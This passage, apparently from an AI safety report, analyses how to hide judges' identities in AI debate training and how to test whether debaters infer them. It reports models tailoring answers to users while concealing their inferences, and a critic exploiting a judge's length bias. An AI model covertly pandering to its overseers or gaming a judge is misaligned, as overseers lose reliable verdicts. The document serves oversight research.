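Even if designers keep recruitment records from the debaters, the debaters can still infer the pool's make-up from its verdicts. Suppose again that rule-minded judges accept an argument from duty 70% of the time and outcome-minded judges accept it 40% of the time. A pool that is 80% rule-minded would accept it 64% of the time, and an evenly split pool 55%. A debater that initially thought the two pools equally likely would need about 180 verdicts, on average, to be 95% sure which one it faced.

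Those verdicts can come from 180 different judges, so fresh pseudonyms and caps on each judge's workload don't help. Debate training would produce far more than 180 verdicts. So hiding the pool's make-up is mainly useful at the start of training, or when debaters trained on one pool argue before another.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whose values a system has learned. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a public dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A debater could learn about a pool from documentation like this, but it would learn most of the same things from the verdicts, so keeping the make-up secret from the public would do more harm than good.

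### Drawing judges independently of the topic

Even a balanced pool does little to hide the judge's identity if the topic of a debate determines who judges it. AI companies already match some work to expertise. Labelbox says that lawyers, doctors and scientists check whether answers meet the standards of their fields. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) also reports strong demand for such experts to grade models' answers.

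Suppose the whole pool is evenly split between rule-minded and outcome-minded judges. Medical questions go to doctors, 80% of whom are rule-minded, and economic questions go to economists, 80% of whom are outcome-minded. The debater can tell from the question which panel it faces, so it can gain 6.8 points on either subject by appealing to that panel's majority, exactly as it would in an unbalanced pool.

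If every judge is equally likely to receive any question, the topic has a likelihood ratio of 1, and debaters can infer nothing about the judge from it. The software has to assign the debates, because judges who chose their own would tend to pick subjects they care about. But a randomly chosen judge may not understand a technical dispute.

For questions that need expertise, designers could balance the judges' moral outlooks within each panel instead. A debater would then know it was addressing a doctor and could use medical terms, but would not know whether that doctor put rules or outcomes first. Designers could also split a question in two, with experts ruling on the medical facts and randomly drawn judges deciding what the scientist or doctor ought to do.

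## Testing whether a debater has seen through the blinding

Designers who have stripped the metadata, paraphrased the questions and balanced the judge pool still need to check whether the debater can tell what type of judge it faces. They can do this in three ways, provided they know each judge's type from a questionnaire that the debaters never see.

| Test | Procedure | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
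| Guess | Show the debater, or a stronger outside model, everything the debater saw, and ask for the judge's type | How often the guess is right, compared with the base rate | A debater may adapt to a judge whose type it can't or won't name |
| Activation | Train a small classifier to predict the judge's type from the debater's internal activity | Accuracy on new judges, compared with a classifier that reads only the text | The debater may not use the information the classifier finds |
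| Swap | Keep the debate fixed, replace one judge's blinded messages with another's, and have the debater write its next speech again | How much the arguments change | Arguments can change for reasons other than the judge's type |

### Asking for a guess

Designers should ask a copy of the debater what type of judge it has, because asking the debater itself during the debate could prompt it to think about the judge. The copy reads the debate so far and gives a probability for each type of judge. Before the judge's first message, the copy's guesses should be no better than the base rate. If they are better, something other than the judge's questions is revealing the judge's type, such as metadata or the way the software assigns judges. Designers should also test several debates by the same judge together, since Lee and colleagues found that guesses improve when a model can combine many texts.

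A stronger outside model does the same job as the auditor in the paraphrasing loop, but on whole debates. If it identifies the judge more accurately than guessing from the base rate would, and the debater does not, then the text contains evidence of the judge's identity that a better debater may find.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, show why the base rate is the right comparison. They gave Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, 7,481 real chatbot conversations and asked it to pick the user's group for seven traits. These are the results for five of them, as F1 scores that roughly equal the percentage of correct answers:

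| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Random guessing | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 33.3 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 25.0 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |
| Education | 33.0 | 33.3 | 59.7 |

Kimi scored well above random guessing when inferring ethnicity, but it would have scored higher by naming the largest group every time. It beat that strategy only for gender and English proficiency.

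An accuracy score can also miss a leak. In the earlier 80/20 pool, the judge's phrase changed the debater's estimate but not its best guess, so the debater would be right 80% of the time with or without the phrase. Designers can avoid this problem by scoring the debater's probabilities instead of its guesses, or by testing with equal numbers of each type of judge and telling the debater that the split is equal.

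### Blinding indices from clinical trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem. They often ask patients to guess whether they received the real treatment or a placebo, and turn the answers into a blinding index. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare the main ones. The index that Bang helped to devise in 2004 gives a separate value for each group:

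Bang's index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

Suppose a debater faces 100 type-A judges. It guesses right 50 times, guesses wrong 20 times and answers "don't know" 30 times. The index is

(50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30

A value of 1 means every guess was right, −1 means every guess was wrong, and 0 means right and wrong guesses were equally common. Researchers often count blinding as successful if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2, or between −0.3 and 0.3 by a looser standard. The debater in the example is at the edge of the looser range.

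But that value alone doesn't show that the debater can recognize type-A judges. It might guess "type A" just as often whoever is judging, perhaps because most of the pool is type A. To find out, designers need its guesses about type-B judges too:

| Debater | Answers about 100 type-A judges (A / B / don't know) | Answers about 100 type-B judges (A / B / don't know) | Bang's index, A and B | Sum | James's index |
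|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes some judges | 50 / 20 / 30 | 20 / 50 / 30 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Favors "type A" whoever is judging | 50 / 20 / 30 | 50 / 20 / 30 | 0.30 and −0.30 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Seldom guesses, but is always right | 15 / 0 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 85 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The opposite signs in the second row show that the debater is only guessing the majority type. Its guesses don't depend on the judge's type, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the two indices add up to zero. In the first row, a guess of "type A" is 2.5 times as likely when the judge is type A as when it isn't.

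Patients often produce the second pattern because they hope they got the real treatment. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) describes an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients who received acupuncture thought it was real, and so did 36 of 45 who received a sham version. Bang's index is 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, so blinding appears to have failed in both. The two values sum to only −0.10 because the groups guessed almost alike. *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?* (2026) uses this sum as its main measure of blinding in a trial of chiropractic treatment.

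James's index, from 1996, gives one value for the whole trial. With two groups, it is

James's index = (1 + d + (1 − d) × k) / 2

where d is the share of "don't know" answers and k compares the number of wrong guesses with the number expected by chance. If no guesses are wrong, k is −1, and if the guesses are random, k is 0. An index of 1 means complete blinding, 0 means none, and 0.5 is what random guessing would produce if nobody answered "don't know".

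James's index is a poor choice for AI debaters because it can never be lower than the share of "don't know" answers. In the third row of the table, the debater is right every time it guesses, but the index is still 0.85. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* of imperfectly blinded trials recounts Bang's objection that "don't know" may be a cautious answer from someone who has a good idea of the right one. In a 1994 statin trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalyze, researchers asked the undecided patients again and made them choose. About 48% of those on the drug and 44% of those on the placebo guessed the drug, so most of them probably didn't know. Designers can also ask an undecided debater again and make it choose, or leave out the "don't know" option from the start.

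The formulas use only counts of answers, so they apply to debates unchanged, but the customary cutoffs are too lenient for debate. In one trial, cardiologists reviewed about 3,500 heart scans and guessed whether an AI system or a technician had made the initial assessment. Bang's index was 0.07 for one group and 0.09 for the other, well inside the stricter range. But the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, so the cardiologists had picked up some cue. Debate training could reward a debater thousands of times for using a cue that weak.

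### Why a failed guess is weak evidence

A debater may infer more about the judge than its answer shows. Timoneda's September 2026 audit, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. Within each topic, the simulated users differed only in the views they expressed. In the abortion conversations, they discussed their views for several turns, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. They then asked the system to place them on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal).

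GPT-5.5 gave a number for the user's politics in only 73 of 250 abortion conversations. Those numbers averaged 0.33 for strongly conservative users and 8.44 for strongly liberal ones, so it could infer their politics well. Its answers on abortion also varied with the user's politics, averaging 4.82 for strongly conservative users and 8.40 for strongly liberal ones on a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal). If designers had counted the 177 missing numbers as "don't know", James's index would have been at least 0.71, which normally counts as successful blinding.

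The audit shows that a model can adapt to a user while declining to say what it has inferred. It doesn't show that a debater could work out a hidden type, because these users had stated their views openly. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found a milder version, in which two models sometimes left out a user's age when asked about it, even though the rest of the answer showed that they had retained it.

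A model may also adapt to a user without having inferred anything about them that it could report, as when models shift their stance in response to loaded terms. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) compared what models could state about people with how closely the models mirrored their views. In the 2025 experiment, 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 requests each. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini then read each student's conversations and described the student's politics. They also explained ten policy issues, both with and without the conversations. The students rated how accurate the description was and how closely each explanation matched their own views.

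Having the conversations did not make the explanations significantly closer to the students' views on average, but it did when the model understood the student. Each extra point of accuracy on a five-point scale went with a rise in similarity, on a four-point scale, of 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. This gives some support to guess tests, since the models that described a student better also mirrored that student more.

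However, some students noticed a difference between the two explanations even when the model could not describe their politics accurately. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models were either inconsistent in long conversations or tailoring their answers without any relevant information, and a guess test would detect neither.

Correct guesses are therefore much more informative than failed ones. If a debater correctly names the judge's type more often than the base rate would predict, the blinding has failed. If it doesn't, the blinding may still have failed, because the debater may be cautious, may be responding to cues it can't describe, or may have no reason to try. Training rewards it for winning debates, not for guessing, so designers can rule out the last explanation by training a copy of the debater with a reward for guessing correctly.

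### Looking inside the model

As a language model reads a text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the text from those numbers. To test a debater, designers would run it on many debates with known judge types and record its activations at the end of the judge's latest message. They would then train a probe to predict the judge's type, using some of the judges for training and the others for testing. If the same judges appeared in both sets, the probe could score well by recognizing individuals.

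Probing requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer can run the test on a closed model. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used an open model, Llama 2, and trained probes for the user's age, gender, education and social class on thousands of artificial conversations. *Reading Between the Prompts* added a "no information" category to its probes, which would be useful for debate too because a well-blinded judge should fall into it.

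The Llama 2 probes were right 94–98% of the time, but *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that this accuracy is weak evidence about the model. A simple classifier that counted short sequences of words in the conversations, without using a language model, scored 92–98%. The simulated users had been written to reveal their traits, so the traits were plain from the text. With real conversations, the best probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained had an F1 of only about 70 when choosing between two equally common groups.

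Garg proposes subtracting what the text alone gives away:

share recovered = (probe − text-only classifier) / (best possible − text-only classifier)

Suppose a text-only classifier correctly identifies the judge's type 65% of the time, the probe does so 72% of the time, and the best possible score is 100%. The probe has then recovered 0.07/0.35, or 20%, of what the classifier missed. The 65% also matters for blinding because, in a balanced pool, it means the judge's messages still contain obvious clues, whether or not this debater has picked up on them.

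Garg points out that a high probe score doesn't prove that the debater uses the information. The information may also be present despite a low score, if the debater represents it in a form the probe wasn't trained to read. Garg reexamines a model trained to play the board game Othello. A simple probe trained to read each square as black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, less than the 80% that a basic summary of the moves could achieve. The same kind of probe reached 99% when researchers relabeled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or empty. A debater might similarly represent its judge as "likely to favor my side" instead of "rule-minded", so designers should train probes for both.

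### Swapping the judge

The swap test measures tailoring directly, so it works even if the debater can't name the judge's type. Designers stop a debate partway through and replace the judge's blinded messages with those of a judge of another type, keeping the question, the debater's side and all the speeches the same. They then have the debater write its next speech many times under each version. Scorers who don't know which judge was involved count how often the speeches appeal to duty, for example, or record which side the debater chooses if it is free to choose.

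A good speech answers the judge's question, so speeches should differ if one judge asks about promises and another about costs. That difference alone doesn't show that the debater is tailoring its arguments to the judge. To test for tailoring, designers can then ask the same question in both versions of the debate, about something neither judge has raised, and compare only the answers to it.

Timoneda's audit included a test of this kind, in which the user followed the abortion conversation by asking whether people should have free access to guns. Only Grok 4.3's answers varied with the user's views on abortion. When it took a position, it replied with just "Yes" to strongly anti-abortion users 35% of the time, and never to users who favored abortion rights. The users had not mentioned guns earlier, so Grok was applying what it had inferred about their general politics.

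The result has two weaknesses. Two AI models scored the answers, and one gave "Yes" and "No" the same score, so the effect was not statistically significant on that model's scores alone. The user also asked the question right after asking Grok to place them politically, which may have drawn Grok's attention to their politics. The result shows that accommodation can spread to a new topic, but not how often this would happen unprompted.

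*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* reports a smaller swap test on ChatGPT. When answering unrelated questions, ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more for users with Republican-style views, and "democracy" and "global" more for those with Democratic-style views. Designers could count words like these in speeches, although this experiment used only three accounts and eight questions.

Swap tests also need controls, because almost any change to the text can change the output. Jain and colleagues gave models long conversations that had nothing to do with the user and then asked for personal advice. Llama 4 Scout became 15 percentage points more likely to tell users they had done nothing wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Pro became 9 points more likely. Designers who compared debates with and without a judge's messages could mistake this effect for tailoring to the judge.

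The most useful control is a swap between two judges of the same type. Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of Kearney and colleagues' experiment, in which models answered the same questions after different people's conversations. When two users had discussed different topics, Gemma 3's salary recommendations to them differed by $1,678 on average if they belonged to the same demographic group, and by $1,681 if they did not. When they had discussed the same topic, the differences were $1,494 and $1,508. Most of the variation was between individuals, some came from the topic, and almost none came from the group. Without the same-group comparison, the $1,681 difference would have looked like evidence that the model was responding to demographics.

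A topic can still stand in for a type of person. Younger users were more likely to have conversations about job searches, and those conversations led to lower salary recommendations. Similarly, a debater could favor the views of one type of judge by reacting to a topic that this type often raises, without inferring anything about the judge.

Averages can also hide tailoring. On abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and at most 5% of its answers to anyone else. When Timoneda scored refusals as neutral, the model's average score barely changed with the user's politics. A swap test should therefore also record which arguments a debater leaves out for some judges.

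### How many debates a test needs

Small leaks take many debates to detect. Suppose a pool is evenly split between two types, so that a fully blinded debater guesses right 50% of the time, and a leak raises this to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the leak at the usual 5% significance level, designers need

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780 debates

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detection. Halving the effect quadruples the number of debates required. A leak that raised accuracy to 60% would take about 190 debates to detect, and one that raised it to 52.5% would take about 3,100.

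If the debater always has to guess, 55% accuracy for both types gives a Bang's index of 0.10 for each. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give an example with 100 guesses per group, where the 95% confidence interval extends 0.20 on either side of the estimate. A test with 200 debates would therefore usually miss such a leak, and designers might wrongly conclude the blinding had worked.

Swap tests need more data because they compare two rates that are both uncertain. To detect a rise from 50% to 55% in how often a debater uses a certain argument, designers need about 1,560 speeches for each type of judge. A model can easily write that many, but speeches written for the same judge are not independent evidence. When Timoneda accounted for answers within a conversation being similar, the p-value for Grok's gun-control result rose from 0.001 to 0.022. Designers should therefore recruit more judges before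 they generate more speeches per judge.

### Testing each new debater

A test result applies only to the model tested. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, a stored profile of the user raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in personal advice by 45 percentage points, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. A stronger debater may also find clues that an earlier one missed, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with Reddit comments.

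A new version of a model can also accommodate different people than the old one did. Timoneda compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. When the older version took a position on abortion, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones, so it accommodated both. The newer version's averages for the same two groups were 4.4 and 3.6, but its answers to strongly conservative users averaged 0.8. With refusals scored as neutral, the two versions had similar overall averages of 5.1 and 4.7.

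Grok 3 is no longer available, so Timoneda could make this comparison only because the February conversations had been saved. Debate designers should likewise keep a fixed set of blinded debates, with the judges' types stored separately, and run all three tests on every new debater. They should also repeat the tests during training, because each round of verdicts can teach a debater to use a cue it previously ignored. The test debates have to stay out of the training data, or the debater could learn the answers.

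## Whether blinding can be complete, and what it costs

A debater may be using a cue too weak for leak tests to detect, so designers need an exact definition of complete blinding to find out whether any design rules this out. Blinding is complete if everything the debater observes is statistically independent of the judge's type. Every possible observation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the debater's estimate of that type stays at the base rate whatever happens in the debate.

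The definition covers all the observations together because two cues that reveal nothing separately can reveal the judge's type in combination. Suppose rule-minded judges always ask about costs in medical debates and never in economic ones, and outcome-minded judges do the reverse. If debates are split evenly between the two topics, both types ask about costs half of the time, so the question alone reveals nothing. The topic alone also reveals nothing, provided the software assigns judges at random. But a debater that knows both the topic and whether the judge asked about costs can tell the judge's type for certain. Designers who tested each channel separately would miss this.

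### Measuring a leak in bits

Mutual information measures how far two things are from being independent. For the judge's type T and the debater's observations O, it is

I(T; O) = sum over all t and o of P(t, o) × log₂( P(t, o) / (P(t) × P(o)) )

The fraction compares how often a type and an observation occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. In the pool of 100 judges from the first section, 30 were rule-minded, and a question about promises was three times as likely to come from a rule-minded judge as from an outcome-minded one:

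| Judge and question | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-minded, asks about promises | 18% | 9.6% | +0.163 |
| Outcome-minded, asks about promises | 14% | 22.4% | −0.095 |
| Rule-minded, does not ask | 12% | 20.4% | −0.092 |
| Outcome-minded, does not ask | 56% | 47.6% | +0.131 |

The contributions add up to about 0.11 bits. Learning the type for certain would take 0.88 bits in this pool, so watching for the question gives the debater about an eighth of that on average. Mutual information is never negative and is zero only if the two variables are independent, so complete blinding means I(T; O) = 0.

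### What rewriting can remove

A paraphraser that works only from the judge's message cannot add information about the judge. This is the data-processing inequality. If the type T affects the message M, and the rewrite R depends on the type only through the message, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; M)

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) states roughly that data processing cannot increase discriminating information. This applies to a paraphraser only if it works from the judge's text alone. A paraphraser that also received the judge's profile could add information. If the profile listed the judge as a doctor, for example, the paraphraser might add medical terms that the judge had not used.

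The inequality does not determine how much information a rewrite removes. Suppose the paraphraser turns half of the questions about promises, chosen at random, into a general question that any judge might ask. The debater then sees the question about promises half as often, and the leak falls from 0.11 bits to 0.04. But when the question does appear, its likelihood ratio is still 3. The leak reaches zero only if the debater is as likely to see any given rewrite from one type of judge as from another.

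Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, measured in bits how much identifying evidence rewriting removes. They took 298 signed peer reviews from an open-review platform, stripped out the names and other direct clues, and built a program to pick the reviewer's own paper from a set of candidates, typically 414. They scored the evidence from content and from style separately. The score for each review was log₂(N × P), where N is the number of candidates and P is the probability the program gave the right one. A score of one bit means that P was twice what random guessing would give.

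| Version of the review | Content | Style | Reviewer's own paper in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.12 bits | 0.43 bits | 63.4% |
| Light rewrite | 1.12 bits | 0.37 bits | 56.7% |
| Heavy rewrite | 1.09 bits | 0.17 bits | 49.7% |

Random ranking would put the right paper in the top ten 5.3% of the time. The heavy rewrite removed about 60% of the information in the style but only 3% of that in the content. These figures are minimums, since they show what one program found, and Wang and Luo did not retrain it on rewritten reviews. The numbers don't carry over to debate, where a judge usually has no paper to match, but the pattern probably does, since the earlier rewriting experiments also showed it.

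### Why verdicts that matter must leak

A complete record of one judge's verdicts would reveal nothing about that judge's type only if every type were equally likely to accept any given argument. Knowing the type would then be useless to a debater, because the argument most likely to persuade one type would also be the most likely to persuade the others.

Tailoring arguments to the judge's type helps a debater only if some argument does better with one type than with another, and verdicts on that argument are then evidence of the judge's type. So if the type affects the verdict, linked verdicts will eventually reveal it, provided the debater uses arguments on which the types differ. This can be very slow if they differ only slightly.

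Linked verdicts can also reveal something about the judge that debaters can't use. For example, if one type of judge tends to favor whoever speaks last, a record of verdicts will show it, but a debater whose place in the order is fixed can't take advantage of it.

Adding noise to the verdicts does not escape the dilemma. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015), in *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*, prove that if a yes-or-no fact depends on a private trait, any version of it that reveals nothing about the trait also reveals nothing about the fact. The earlier example shows why. Rule-minded judges accept an argument from duty 70% of the time and outcome-minded judges 40%. Suppose the software reports "accepted" with probability a when the judge accepted the argument, and with probability b when the judge rejected it. The two types then appear to accept it at these rates:

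rule-minded: 0.7a + 0.3b

outcome-minded: 0.4a + 0.6b

The rates are equal only if a = b, meaning the report doesn't depend on the verdict. Flipping verdicts at random therefore hides the type completely only at a flip rate of 50%, which leaves the debater no information about the real verdicts to learn from.

Verdicts with more than two possible outcomes offer a way out. Suppose judges choose among the three answers to the scientist's dilemma:

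| Judge's choice | Rule-minded | Outcome-minded |
|---|---|---|
| Stop working | 20% | 40% |
| Go public | 50% | 50% |
| Stay quiet | 30% | 10% |

If the software reports only whether the judge chose going public, the debater learns something about the verdict and nothing about the type. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* calls this "nontrivial" perfect privacy, where the output depends on the useful data but not on the private data. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) gives the exact conditions under which it is possible. According to Asoodeh and colleagues, it is always possible when the verdict has more possible outcomes than there are types. Real judges differ in too many ways for that result to help much. The method also discards the part of the verdict on which the types disagree, which on a moral question may be the part designers most want to know.

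Software that knows each judge's type can also hide it by changing selected verdicts. Zhao and Gordon prove that if an algorithm must give two groups positive results equally often, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least the gap between the groups' true rates. Here the gap is 30 points. To make both types appear to accept the duty argument 55% of the time, the software would have to change 15% of each type's verdicts, turning some acceptances by rule-minded judges into rejections and some rejections by outcome-minded judges into acceptances.

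This changes fewer verdicts than flipping 25% at random, and it hides the judge's type completely. But the software would need information on how each type rules on every argument, and it would overrule judges because of their outlook.

The same problem affects the judge's questions. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), another result about fairness, proves that when two groups have different outcome rates, a feature cannot help predict the outcome if it is independent of the group both overall and among cases with the same outcome. In a debate, the outcome is the verdict, and the feature could be a sign of doubt in the judge's question. Suppose judges of both types show doubt in 60% of the debates in which they will reject the duty argument and in 20% of those in which they will accept it. Rule-minded judges then show doubt 32% of the time and outcome-minded judges 44%, because outcome-minded judges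 reject the argument more often. Doubt that warns a debater about a weak argument therefore also reveals a little about the judge's type.

### A silent judge who never returns

All these results concern what a debater learns while it can still use the information. A judge can stay fully hidden as an individual by saying nothing until the debate is over and never judging the same debaters again. The verdict may still reveal something about the judge's type, but by then there is nothing left to tailor. This works only under certain conditions, and most real protocols break at least one:

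| Condition | A protocol that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The software draws judges at random, whatever the question | Panels of experts assigned by subject |
| The debaters receive no metadata about the judge | Chat applications with stored memory |
| The judge sends nothing before the last speech, and the number of rounds is fixed | The 2023 debates by Michael and colleagues, in which judges wrote comments and decided when to stop |
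| Nothing connects the verdict to the judge's other verdicts | Training against a single AI judge |

Under these conditions, the judge's type cannot affect anything the debaters see before their last speech, so the mutual information between the two is zero. The debaters can still know the make-up of the judge pool and tailor their arguments to the majority.

Writing nothing during the debate also protects well-known judges. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting online writing doesn't remove it from models that have already learned from it. If the judge stays silent, those models have no new text to compare with that writing.

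The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues came very close to this design. The researchers generated the debates in advance, had each participant judge only one, and did not train the debaters on the verdicts. Debate still helped these judges, so a silent judge can work in practice, at least for factual questions.

Training usually breaks the last condition. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to play two roles, one solving mathematics problems and the other criticizing the solutions. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed throughout, judged each exchange by voting eight times, and the share of votes was the reward. Although the judge never asked a question, the critic learned in early runs that the judge favored long answers. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem.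 Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

The researchers solved the problem by limiting critiques to 150 words. With this limit, debate training reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic, and it held up much better as training continued. Restricting debaters may therefore work where hiding the judge's identity cannot. But a word limit helps only against a bias toward length, and the researchers warn that it can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle point.

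Irving and colleagues were less concerned about debaters that use information from earlier debates. They argue that this doesn't change optimal play, because in a zero-sum game a debater can do just as well by treating each debate separately. That may be true of perfect players who already know how the judge decides, but those players would already be tailoring their arguments to the judge. A debater that doesn't at first know the judge's type can learn it from earlier debates.

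### Comparing four set-ups

Each row of this table adds to the measures in the row above, except that the silent judge has no questions to paraphrase.

| Set-up | Channels still open | What the judge gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata removed | Running probabilities, reply delay, question counts, wording, topic, linked verdicts, base rates | Answers that take account of the judge's situation and expertise |
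| Plus a standardized interface | Wording, topic, linked verdicts, base rates | Immediate follow-up questions, and the choice of when to stop |
| Plus paraphrasing | Topic, traces of wording, linked verdicts, base rates | Exact wording and emphasis, and time spent checking rewrites |
| Silent one-time judge | Base rates | All questions, and the chance to improve with practice |

The first set-up is worth using in almost any debate, because a well-written question can restore most of what the judge loses. The next two make more sense when the judge's questions are valuable and different types of judge rule very differently. Neither stops debaters from learning about the judge through verdicts, so designers also need to rotate judges or prevent debaters from linking verdicts to the same judge. Only the silent judge set-up removes all the evidence about the individual judge, but it suits some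 questions much better than others.

### What silence and secrecy cost

A silent judge can't ask for missing evidence or discover a misunderstanding, and the debaters have no chance to notice either problem. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, about 24 ended in a wrong verdict. In 46% of those, the honest debater hadn't presented important evidence, and in 17% the judge had misread or misinterpreted the question. These judges could ask questions, so questions don't prevent every such mistake.

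An opposing debater can make up for part of this loss. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debate made human judges more accurate, whereas a single adviser left their accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

A silent judge is least suitable when the right answer depends on the judge's own circumstances. Michael and colleagues suggest letting debaters gather information from a user before committing to an answer, but warn that the debaters might then steer the user toward a reading of the question that goes against the user's interests. A silent judge avoids that danger, but someone has to put all the relevant facts into the question beforehand.

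Hiding a judge's expertise makes it harder for debaters to explain things at the right level. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until it reaches a step simple enough for the judge to check. Which step is simple enough depends on what the judge understands. A debater that doesn't know this may stop at a step the judge can't check, or waste time breaking down one the judge could have checked at once.

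Designers could disclose the judge's expertise and hide everything else, but expertise may be related to the hidden traits. In the earlier example, 80% of the doctors were rule-minded and 80% of the economists were outcome-minded. Telling a debater the judge's profession would reveal 0.28 bits about the judge's outlook, more than twice as much as the question about promises. Balancing the outlooks within each profession would prevent this.

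Using each judge only once also makes it harder to find out who judges well. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, two judges decided 36 debates between them and got every one right. Some of that may be luck, but designers who never reuse a judge could not find out whether it was, or give good judges more work.

Bad judges are just as hard to find. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple rules to the past decisions of judges in the criminal justice system. The rules explained 67–98% of each judge's cases, but one judge's rules predicted other judges' decisions poorly. Two of the judges disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger, a pattern nobody could have found from one decision per judge.

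When judges return, designers can solve this problem by linking each judge's verdicts in a private file that auditors can read but debaters cannot. For one-time judges, designers could add a few practice debates with known answers, although these would not reveal an unusual moral outlook.

### Telling both debaters about the judge

If complete blinding has such serious drawbacks, designers could instead tell both debaters the judge's type. In court, similarly, the lawyers on both sides know who the judges are. Designers could still withhold the judge's name, since revealing it could expose the judge to pressure from people with a stake in the verdict. According to Wang and Luo, reviewers faced harassment and attempted bribery after the OpenReview leak.

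The strongest reason for equal disclosure is that debaters can expose pandering only if they recognize it. Suppose one debater works out that the judge is rule-minded and fills its speeches with appeals to duty. An opponent that doesn't know the judge's type may take these for ordinary arguments. With that knowledge, the opponent can tell the judge that the other side is appealing to the judge's outlook to avoid a weak point.

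This fits the original proposal for debate, although Irving and colleagues do not discuss revealing the judge's type. They expect that a debater can win by pointing out that its opponent is trying to manipulate the judge, and they suggest instructing judges to punish misleading behavior that the other side reveals. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns. That might show a debater what its opponent had inferred about the judge, but then both debaters would have that inference.

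Two earlier results weakly support this view. Rahman and colleagues found that telling both debaters the judge's persona did not make AI judges less accurate on the study's factual questions. Liu and colleagues found that people who spotted a persuasive tactic were less likely to side with the debater using it.

Equal disclosure has three weaknesses. The first is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. Irving and colleagues ask whether a debater could change the judge's mind if its opponent opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. Accusing the opponent of pandering might not help, because an argument that matches the judge's view will not feel like pandering. On a moral question, appealing to the judge's view may not even be misleading. For example, if a debater warns a rule-minded judge that its opponent is appealing to duty, the judge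 may reply that duty is what matters.

Disclosure can also leave the judge hearing only one side. The original game lets both debaters defend the same answer, so if both know the judge's view, both may choose the answer the judge favors, as the models in the stance-choice experiment tended to do. Assigning the sides in advance prevents this, but both debaters then know from the start whose side the judge favors.

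Finally, equally informed debaters do not always restrain each other. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model as both solver and critic, with the same judge, but the critic still dominated until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. This is not a clean test of exposure, because the solver could not reply to the critique in the basic version of their protocol.

Disclosure is less risky if several people with different outlooks judge each debate. An appeal that pleases the rule-minded members of a balanced panel may put off the others, so both debaters have a reason to seek arguments that persuade everyone. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one remedy for belief bias. When Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven, a weighted vote raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining AI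 judges significantly improved their accuracy, so this remedy may require human judges.
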